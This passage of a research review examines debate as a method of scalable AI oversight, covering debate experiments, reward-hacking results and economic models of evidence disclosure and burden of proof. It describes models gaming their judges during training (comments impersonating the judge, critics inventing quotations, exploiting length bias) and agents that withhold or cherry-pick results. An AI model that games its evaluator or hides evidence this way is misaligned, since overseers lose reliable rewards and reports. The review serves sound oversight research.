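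The same researcher objected that the critic can agree with the proposer, so the format resembles a grader with an assistant more than a contest between opponents. The team accepted this description. The study therefore provides little evidence about critics whose reward depends on making the judge reject the solution.

Figures from the same discussion weaken the claim that successful judges verify what the critic says. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the team now suspects that much of the gain comes from judges adopting the verdict of a critic that is a better classifier.

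Mathematics problems, which the team added later, raise another doubt about comparing debate with consultancy. With the gpt-oss pair, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who saw only the solution, with nobody defending it, scored 0.750. Debate here only undid the damage that one-sided advocacy had caused. In the three successful pairings, the gains on code and puzzles do not have this problem, because debate also beat the judge who saw only the solution.

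The main study had five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together, so nobody can yet say which condition matters more. Each pairing also used models from one family, so the critic and the judge may have overlooked the same errors.

### People who lack knowledge and models that already have it

Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debate to people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges answered before and after the debate. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic.

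In the basic debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes the contrast less impressive. The final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people in each condition. More confident judgments were more often right, however. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence, which were 28% of the total. An overseer who is allowed to decline to decide could therefore rule only when confident.

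An earlier study with more judgments gives firmer support. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies on claims that experts had checked. The GPT-4o debaters had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Much of the difference came from judges who were right at the start. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

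The models that Carro and colleagues used as judges showed no such consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models could probably answer most of the questions from their training data, so a debate added little information and risked changing correct answers to wrong ones.

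The team also instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, to imitate people who start out wrong. Debate then corrected some models and misled others further. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% under this instruction, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the team told each model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so a wrong answer might reflect obedience instead of persuasion. Rahman and colleagues had a better result with judge models that imitated particular people. These judges reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

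Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best within an intermediate range of asymmetry. A judge much weaker than the debaters cannot evaluate their arguments, and a judge about as strong as they are gains nothing from hearing them. This is consistent with the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues on tasks with no hidden text, where debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was far weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model.

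The idea is plausible, but the new evidence for it is thin. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they call their interpretation tentative. They propose that the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the debaters was too small for it to benefit. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy and then moved in opposite directions. The people in the study, who presumably had the widest gap, did benefit.

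Their other explanation, which fits better, is that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge doesn't know, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. On this account, the people did well because the debaters told them things about unfamiliar subjects. They lacked facts, much like a judge in a hidden-text debate, although nobody had hidden a document from them. Prior beliefs are a separate obstacle. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors, which averaging over more evaluators would not remove.

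Carro and colleagues found some benefit from using several judges. When groups of people voted after the debate, with confident votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added no further improvement. Panels of copies of one model did not improve significantly under any rule, and forcing them to agree made them worse, because judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Panels of mixed models showed the opposite pattern, but they were also given varied personas, so either kind of diversity could explain the difference.

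### Debate as protection against reward hacking

Judging is harder during training than in a test, because the model keeps adapting to the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* directly tests whether an opponent limits this. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw the question and the solution but not the correct answer, which the team used only for measurement.

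In the baseline, the model's reward was the fraction of eight separate judge votes that accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and wrote a short criticism before the judge voted. If the solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The critic's reward could therefore rise only if the solution's reward fell, unlike in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

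Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

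Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The stability is more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop the baseline training at the right moment.

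The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The team solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and thinks players will probably hack the judge by default if nothing restrains them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics complained about ambiguous wording in the problems and rarely conceded that a solution was right, although one of the prompts told them to confirm correct solutions.

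To test a weaker judge, the team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to 50 words. The baseline then broke down faster. Debate still helped, but the critic began bluffing by making up quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved the judge's verdicts and brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

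This result qualifies the finding that rebuttals add little. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had no reason to bluff, so the proposer had little to rebut. When the critic's reward depends on rejection, it has a reason to bluff, and a judge too weak to detect the bluff needs someone to point it out. The stronger judge in the training experiments did not need this help, and rebuttals gave no advantage there.

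A further test suggests that the judge limited the chance of refutation more than the critic did, because the judge often failed to recognise errors that the critic could find. The team used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's decisions were erratic or hard to change.

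All of this concerns mathematics, where a problem contains everything needed to solve it and a critic can redo the work. The team notes that in subjective tasks, judges may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### Persuasion when both debaters have the same evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two language models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Both had the full story, so a failure in the debate could not come from something one debater knew and the other didn't. Their instructions forbade them to invent facts. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate, without having read the story, and chose between the two suspects.

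In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in the judge. The four techniques were repeating an early piece of information so that it would dominate later judgment, reasoning with logical fallacies, using technical jargon, and writing at greater length. The side using the technique was sometimes right about the suspect and sometimes wrong. On average, the technique moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

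The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Length had the largest estimate and was also the least purely stylistic technique, because the longer arguments contained an additional supporting reason. The average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary attempt at manipulation. Liu and colleagues first tried each debate on six language models and kept it only if the technique moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

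Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side naming the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The comparison is therefore between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

The 30% of judges who noticed which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not notice. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other factors, such as motive or opportunity. Attention to physical evidence may help, or more careful readers may just be more likely to mention it. Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence before they decide.

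Neither debater had private information, so it cannot explain any of these errors. The judges' ignorance of the story may still have contributed, since someone with the story at hand could have discounted the jargon and looked for the clue. The experiment also gave the techniques to only one side at a time. In training, both copies would presumably learn them, which might cancel out some of the advantage but also make the debates less informative for the judge.

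### Missing facts or a weak judge

The gains for human judges in the studies by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues belong largely with the hidden-text results. In both, the debaters brought knowledge that the judges lacked but could use. Supplying such knowledge is the best-supported use of debate, and when it fails, the remedy is better access to evidence.

In the experiments on code, puzzles and mathematics, the judge could see the whole problem, so the failures there came from the judge's own weakness. More facts would not have helped a judge who stopped checking once a critic appeared, or who believed made-up quotations from a problem it could read. Better critics, replies to critics and limits on length did help, though each required the judge to have some ability already. The experiment with invented countries combines a weak judge with missing facts, but most of its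 failures also come from the judge. Judges could request the missing facts, and they asked for the wrong ones or misread the answers.

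## Interested parties who can show or hide evidence

A judge in the hidden-text experiments could trust that a quotation was genuine but not that it was representative. Economists study this problem with *disclosure games*, in which interested parties choose which verifiable evidence to show, and a decision maker draws conclusions from what they show and what they leave out. The decision maker in these models usually reasons perfectly, so the models separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of a judge's weak reasoning.

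### Why a single party may disclose everything

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. His commission rises with the quantity he sells, so he always wants the buyer to think better of the product, and the buyer knows this.

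Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the salesman can either prove it or say nothing. If the buyer infers nothing from silence and expects 0.5, every salesman with a product better than 0.5 gains by proving it. Only salesmen with products below 0.5 then stay silent. Those products average 0.25, so a buyer who realises this lowers the estimate to 0.25. Salesmen with products between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving their quality, which lowers the estimate for silence to 0.125. This continues until the buyer takes silence to mean a quality of 0, and by then every salesman with a better product has proved its quality. Economists call this *unravelling*.

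Milgrom's proof skips the intermediate steps. In equilibrium, the buyer never rates a product below its true quality, because the salesman would then do better to prove the true quality. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy also cannot overrate products on average. Since the buyer's estimates are never too low and are not too high on average, they must all be correct. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

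A single self-interested party with no opponent can thus give the buyer all of its information, but only under strong assumptions. The buyer must know which way the salesman wants to sway the decision. Milgrom points out that the buyer must also, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. An AI agent that computes many statistics and reports the most striking is acting like the salesman. If it has 100 results spread evenly between 0 and 1 and shows the best five, they will average about 0.97, and the lowest will be about 0.95. A reader who knows that there are 100 results can infer that the other 95 average a little under 0.48, which puts the overall average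 at about 0.5, but a reader who thinks the agent ran only five tests will believe the average is 0.97. Milgrom suggests treating the number of data points as uncertain but leaves that problem to others.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' preferences. If the decision maker is not, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

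A naive judge, who takes the evidence at face value and never asks what is missing, reaches the truth when two opposed lawyers have the same file. Whenever the judge's opinion becomes too favourable to one side, the other lawyer has a document that would correct it and a reason to produce it. The lawyers therefore leave nothing relevant out, and the judge does not have to infer anything from silence.

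*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition behind this result as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. Directly opposed parties satisfy this, since any mistake that helps one hurts the other. But the party who wants the truth known must also have the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts assumed, as did most early work on several senders, that all the informed parties had identical information. If only one lawyer has the decisive document, the other may want the truth to come out but can't prove it, and the naive judge stays wrong.

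The experiments with QuALITY stories met this condition, because both debaters had read the story. That helps explain why judges who read two separate one-sided cases did almost as well as judges who read a debate.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied informed speakers who address a decision maker in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" for correct conclusions when the decision maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. This is encouraging for debate, where complete proofs are rare, but the result is for speakers who are all informed.

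Competition between parties whose interests are not opposed can make oversight worse. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model firms that compete to develop an innovation and know more than the regulator about its possible harms. In the model, competition makes it harder for the regulator to get that information from the firms, and the more firms there are, the less likely they are to persuade the regulator to approve the innovation.

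Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug works for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug has more than an even chance of working for them. Each company decides, before knowing the results, whether to let patients learn if its own drug will work for them. The table shows the two companies' shares of all patients.

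| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company gains by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Both companies would earn more if they agreed to reveal their results. If each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, each wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

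Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise from this example. In their model, competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender alone could supply any additional information that the senders could produce together. Two debaters with the same text nearly meet this condition, within the limits on how much they can quote, but debaters who each know only their own work do not.

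The guarantee also assumes that no sender can obscure another's evidence. *Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares two kinds of debate in which two debaters address an audience one after the other. In a constructive debate, the second debater can only add information, while in a toxic debate, the second can obscure what the first revealed. When the debaters' interests are exactly opposed, or when both are risk-neutral, constructive debates reveal the truth and toxic ones reveal nothing. Real debates presumably fall between these extremes, but the contrast supports rules that stop a debater from obscuring an opponent's evidence, such as the length limits on the critic in Google DeepMind's training experiment.

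### When the party may have nothing to show

Unravelling depends on the judge finding silence suspicious, but a party may be silent because it has no evidence. In Dye's 1985 model, a party has evidence with probability q and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose again that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A party with evidence shows it only if it indicates a higher quality than the judge would infer from silence, so the party discloses any quality above some threshold t and hides the rest.

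Silence now comes from two groups. Uninformed parties have weight 1 − q and an average quality of 0.5. Informed parties with something to hide have weight qt and an average quality of t/2. After silence, the judge should therefore estimate the quality as

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A party whose evidence is exactly at the threshold does equally well by showing or hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

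qt²/2 + (1 − q)t = (1 − q)/2,

with the solution t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance q that the party has evidence | Threshold t | Cases in which it hides evidence | Silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The threshold falls as the party becomes more likely to have evidence, consistent with Jung and Kwon (1988), but it falls slowly. Even when the party has evidence 99% of the time, the 1% chance that it has none lets it hide the worst 9% of results. Parties hide evidence about as often at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.5 because the threshold is lower but more of them have evidence to hide.

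The judge's estimates are right on average but wrong for two groups. Cases with hidden evidence have an average quality of t/2, but the judge rates them at t, twice their real value. Parties that really have no evidence have an average quality of 0.5, but the judge rates them at 0.24 when q = 0.9.

The judge also has to know q, the probability that the party has evidence. Suppose the judge thinks this is 50% when it is really 90%. The judge rates silence at 0.41, and informed parties hide everything below that. The true average after silence is then about 0.27, so the judge rates silence too highly even though every document shown is genuine.

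A judge's doubt about whether a party has evidence therefore helps that party hide it, and the judge can reduce that doubt without seeing the evidence. If tamper-proof logs show that an AI agent ran a certain test, the agent can no longer pretend to have no result, so q is 1 for that test and unravelling starts again. The logs need to record only that the test took place, provided that the agent could disclose the result.

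### A second party with evidence of its own

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that when disclosure is free, facing an opponent with different evidence does not make a party more forthcoming. In their model, a claim is either true or false, and each party may have its own piece of evidence about it. Once we know whether the claim is true, learning one party's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's. Each party wants to raise or lower the judge's belief in the claim as far as possible, regardless of the truth.

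The figures in the table also apply here if quality means the probability that a sender's evidence gives to the claim. With q = 0.5, a sender who supports the claim hides any evidence that puts the claim's probability below 0.41, with or without an opponent. The judge combines this sender's message with whatever the other sender provides, and a better impression from the first message always leads to a better final impression, so the sender's best choice is the same as it would be alone. The judge still benefits from the second sender's evidence, but the second sender's presence does not make the first disclose more.

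This changes when disclosure has a cost, such as a lawyer's time or the loss of a trade secret. A sender then withholds some evidence that is more favourable than what the judge will infer from silence, because the difference isn't worth the cost. The sender also expects the other sender's evidence to move the judge towards the truth anyway, which makes paying to disclose even less attractive. If that evidence would settle the question completely, the sender would gain nothing by paying to disclose.

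When disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less if the other discloses more. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second sender can leave the judge worse off overall, even if the two have opposite interests. Lower disclosure costs can also hurt the judge. They see this as a reason for caution about arguments for adversarial procedures in arbitration and litigation, where disclosure costs are often substantial. A tight limit on quotations might have a similar effect in a debate between AI systems, since each quotation takes up space a debater could have used for something else.

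The effect reverses when senders can be penalized for hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If a sender is only just willing to risk a penalty to hide bad news, silence must leave the judge with a better opinion than the sender thinks the facts justify. The sender expects the other party's evidence to lower that opinion, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Each sender therefore discloses more when the other does, and adding a sender always helps the judge.

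For oversight, this suggests combining a second party with penalties for concealment discovered later. A second party alone is less promising when the two parties have different evidence. However, the model assumes that the judge knows how likely each sender is to have evidence and what the costs are, and an overseer of AI systems may not know these things.

### When parties can lie

All of these results assume that nobody can forge evidence. With cheap talk, a judge can ignore a single party that wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If a statement would persuade the judge, that party will make it in every case, so the judge learns nothing from it. An opponent who wants the opposite verdict has the same credibility problem.

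Gentzkow and Kamenica cite an exception from Battaglini (2002), in which two senders free to make any claim without proof or penalty can reveal everything if the uncertainty has several dimensions. But the result offers little help in a contest over a single yes-or-no answer, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply the theory of cheap talk to language models. They prove that a debate between models rewarded only for convincing the judge always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. They also tested six pairs of models in competitive debates about errors in other models' answers. For four pairs, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the pair's better model working alone, on a measure that rewards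 finding as many of the errors as possible. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

The theorem concerns the worst equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues accept that it is compatible with the successful debates over hidden texts. It also doesn't apply to statements the judge can verify, such as the checked quotations in those debates. Chen and colleagues got better results when they asked the models to collaborate. But they also asked the debaters to look for faults in their own claims and report their confidence, so the improvement may not come from removing the competition.

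Many real claims can be faked, but doing so may take effort or damage the reporter's reputation. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two opposed senders who both know the exact truth and report to a decision maker with two options. A lie takes more effort or does the sender more harm the further it departs from the truth. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the senders sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the decision maker learns only part of what they know and sometimes makes mistakes. Other equilibria reveal everything the decision maker needs, but they depend on strange beliefs, such as that a sender who made an unexpected report was deliberately harming itself.

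A single source may do better than this if the judge is sceptical enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that project scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the judge should approve projects above zero. An advocate who knows the score gains 6 from approval and loses 1 for every point by which its report differs from the truth. If the judge approves reports of 3 or more, the advocate gains by exaggerating any score between −3 and 3, so the judge wrongly approves the 15% of projects that score between −3 and 0. If the judge requires a report of 6 or more, exaggeration is worthwhile only for projects above zero, and every decision is correct.

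The sceptical judge gains nothing from a second source but must know exactly how much approval is worth to the advocate. If the judge underestimates this and approval is worth 8, projects scoring as low as −2 get through. The judge also rejects an honest report of 4.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use a model of this kind to compare one source with two. They confirm that a sufficiently sceptical receiver can be better off with a single source. They apply the same restrictions on the receiver's beliefs to both arrangements, to avoid comparing the best case for one with the worst case for the other. Under those restrictions, an opposed second source helps if it has enough to lose by lying. As it has more to lose, the errors it causes disappear, but it still limits how far the first source can exaggerate.

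By this reasoning, an opponent who loses little by lying may add as many errors as it removes. The critic in the Google DeepMind experiment fit this description when it invented quotations that a weak judge often believed. Making one party lose more by lying can also lead others to reveal more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when senders have separate evidence and lose something by falsifying it, each reveals more if the other does. But Sanesi and Vaccari assume that both sources know the exact truth, so their case for competition does not cover an opponent who lacks the relevant facts.

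### Who should lose when nobody produces evidence

A judge who cannot tell whether a party is hiding something still has to decide how to interpret silence. Courts do this by assigning the burden of proof, a rule about which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the two sides submit but not how much they know, so the unravelling argument does not apply. Shin still finds a simple decision rule that accounts for how well informed each side is likely to be and shows how the arbitrator should adjust when that changes.

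Suppose a developer and an auditor disagree about whether a system is safe, and a single record, equally likely to favour either side, would settle the matter. The developer has the record with probability 0.9 and the auditor with probability 0.5, and each shows it only if it helps their case. If the record favours the developer, there is a 10% chance that nobody shows it, because the developer may not have it. If it favours the auditor, that chance is 50%. The record is therefore five times as likely to go unshown when it favours the auditor, so if neither side shows it, the judge should rule for the auditor with 83% confidence.

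| Rule when nobody produces the record | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|
| Developer loses | 95% |
| Judge tosses a coin | 85% |
| Auditor loses | 75% |

The burden of proof should fall on the better-informed side, because the judge can infer more from its silence. The verdict is then right with probability ½ + ½ × max(a, b), where a and b are the two sides' chances of having the record. If the auditor never had the record and the other side had it 90% of the time, the judge would still be right 95% of the time. In this example, even an extreme difference in information doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as the judge knows which side is better informed. If the judge wrongly puts the burden on an auditor who never has the record, only half of the verdicts are correct.

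Shin (1997), *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares arbitrators who investigate for themselves with arbitrators who listen to the opposing parties. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator would be as well informed as the parties are on average, because improvements in a party's information bring increasing returns. The formula above has a similar property. Raising the auditor's chance of having the record from 0.5 to 0.7 makes no difference, but raising the developer's from 0.9 to 1 makes every verdict correct. An investigator who has the record with probability 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and guesses when it is missing is right 85% of the time.

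*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to adversarial procedures. In its model, gathering evidence is costly. The adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator averages a whole sample. The parties may be better informed than the investigator, but extreme evidence can be unrepresentative, and neither procedure is always better. This matters for questions such as whether most papers in a field support a claim, which depend on a large body of evidence and may have no single decisive record.

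A burden of proof can also change what the parties do. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, consider a patient who sues a physician for negligence. Both have access to a basic file, and each may also have access to a second file with more evidence. Suppose the court presumes negligence whenever it sees only the basic file. A physician with a favourable second file will then produce it, so a physician's silence suggests negligence and the presumption is justified.

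But the opposite presumption can be justified too. If the court does not hold physicians liable on the basic file alone, physicians have no reason to pay to produce more. The court can then infer little from their silence, and patients who have only the basic file do not sue. Both patterns are stable, and perfectly rational judges could end up in either. A law that places the burden of proof on the physician can steer everyone towards the first, which is preferable when patients rarely have access to the second file. Demougin and Fluet judge the rules by how well they encourage physicians to take care, rather than by how accurate the verdicts are. That goal is closer to what a developer wants when verdicts serve as rewards in training.

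Demougin and Fluet also describe an alternative that needs no general rule, in which the judge can announce during the case how they will rule if nobody produces more evidence. In a debate between AI systems, the judge could say before the last round that a claim about test results will fail unless the debater who ran the tests supplies the records. A debater with good results would then have a strong reason to supply them. The judge still needs to find out who could have the records, from access logs or by questioning the debaters.

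## Debates in which one debater knows more than the other

In the safety record example, the judge was right 95% of the time even when only the developer could have the record. The judge could do this well because a single document settled the matter, nobody could forge it, and the judge knew who was likely to have it. But an AI agent that has spent days on a project may know thousands of small facts about its own work, few of which settle anything alone. The judge may not even realise that the agent's opponent has never seen them.

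### What a second debater adds in theory

Young's March 2026 model measures how much two AI systems with different knowledge gain by debating. Answers are points in a space with many dimensions. A system's knowledge is a subspace, a flat region such as a line or plane that contains every answer the system can represent. An arrow of length 1 points towards answers that are better according to a written list of principles. The best score a system can reach alone, K, is the length of the arrow's shadow on the system's subspace. K is 1 if the arrow lies inside the subspace and 0 if the two are at right angles.

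A second system may cover directions that the first one lacks. The arrow's shadow on these extra directions has length η (eta), which Young calls the value of the second system's private information. The extra directions are at right angles to the first subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the score of the two systems together, and the gain from debate is

√(K² + η²) − K,

where K belongs to the better of the two systems. For K = 0.8, the results are:

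| Value of what the other system adds (η) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 |

When η is small, the gain is roughly η²/2K, so halving η cuts the gain to a quarter. Young doubts that such a small gain would make a debate worthwhile. When η is large compared with K, the gain is close to η itself. Each additional debater adds less than the one before. If a system starts at 0.5 and each new debater contributes an η of 0.3, the first three raise the score by 0.083, 0.073 and 0.065.

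Young considers three cases. When both systems have the same knowledge, η is zero. When only one knows the better answer, Young expects competition to reveal it. When each knows part of the better answer, which Young calls the compositional case, they have to combine what they know.

The wish to win can prevent this. Suppose each debater can either contribute what it knows to a joint answer or argue for its own position. With invented numbers, the joint answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.8 if neither does, and 0.5 if only one does. Each debater receives this score, plus a bonus λ (lambda) if it argued for its own position. If the first debater contributes, the second will too as long as λ is below 0.5. But the first debater gets 1 by contributing and 0.8 + λ by arguing, so it contributes only if λ is below 0.2. When λ is between 0.2 and 0.5, the first debater argues even though the second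 would have matched its contribution.

This threshold of 0.2 equals the gain from cooperation, so when two debaters have little to offer each other, even a small reward for winning stops them from cooperating. The original debate game gives them even less reason to cooperate, because neither side benefits from a better joint answer. Young suggests weaker competition, or full cooperation, when the aim is to combine knowledge.

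### Why the formula does not settle the question

The formula gives the value of pooling what two systems know. Young assumes that debate achieves this pooling, but the dispute is about whether self-interested debaters will reveal what they know.

Young examines withholding separately. In each round, one debater reveals some fraction γ (gamma) of the most useful information it could have revealed. At γ = 0.1, full disclosure takes roughly ten times as many rounds, and at γ = 0 the debaters exchange nothing useful, however long they talk. Young expects γ to be near 1 when the bonus for winning is below the threshold and near 0 when it is above, but does not derive this from the debaters' choices in each round.

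Young's example of one-sided knowledge actually describes two specialists, each of whom knows something the other doesn't. The two systems share one direction, and each also has a private one. The ideal answer lies halfway between the two private directions, so each system scores 0.71 alone and the pair scores 1.

Suppose instead that Alice knows everything Bob knows, and more. Bob then adds no new direction, so η is zero and the formula gives a gain of zero. This is correct in that Bob cannot improve on the best answer Alice could give, but an overseer wants to know whether Alice will give it. The model assumes that a single system produces its best answer and that the judge scores every answer perfectly. With such a judge, Alice could not benefit from lying, and the overseer would not need Bob. Young acknowledges that a less reliable judge might fail to recognise a better answer that only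 one side knows.

The same gap explains how Young's model, in which equally informed debaters gain nothing, can be compatible with the hidden-text experiments. In the human debates of 2023, both debaters had read the story, yet the debates helped judges more than consultancies did. The debaters helped a judge see which of two known answers was right, a benefit that the formula leaves out, rather than finding a better answer together.

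Bob can provide that benefit even if he knows less than Alice, as long as she can't tell where his knowledge ends. Suppose Alice's report rests on 100 facts and Bob has seen the evidence for 30 of them. If she lies about one fact without knowing which 30 he has checked, there is a 30% chance that he has seen the evidence for it. But if she knows which 30, she can lie about the other 70 without facing an informed opponent. An overseer who can't show Bob everything should therefore choose what he sees at random and keep the choice from Alice.

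### What happens when evidence is unevenly spread

Nobody appears to have published a debate experiment that gives the evidence to only one debater. The usual terms make this gap easy to miss. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls a debate "information-asymmetric" when both debaters read the source text and the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study held the debaters constant across conditions, so asymmetry varied only with the judge. Young also notes that no current work tests debates between systems with different knowledge.

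The nearest evidence comes from AI agents that are trying to cooperate. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted a test from social psychology in which the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill and that a town and a city both have shelter ready. Each agent also knows one fact the others don't: the river is almost level with the bridge to the city, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, or a fire has blocked the truck. Only the four facts together show that the hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice.

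Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they seldom tried to find out what the others knew. Larger groups did worse. People had the same trouble, though less severely. On three of the tasks, groups of people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Yet the GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when they had all the facts from the start (73.3% against 60.4%).

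If agents with a common goal share so little information, there is no good reason to assume that rivals would share everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because nobody told these agents that their information differed, whereas a debater usually has reason to suspect that the other side is hiding something. Li and colleagues also found that a simple structured communication protocol improved results substantially. A similar protocol might help in a debate, but a rival may follow the rules and still choose disclosures that suit its case.

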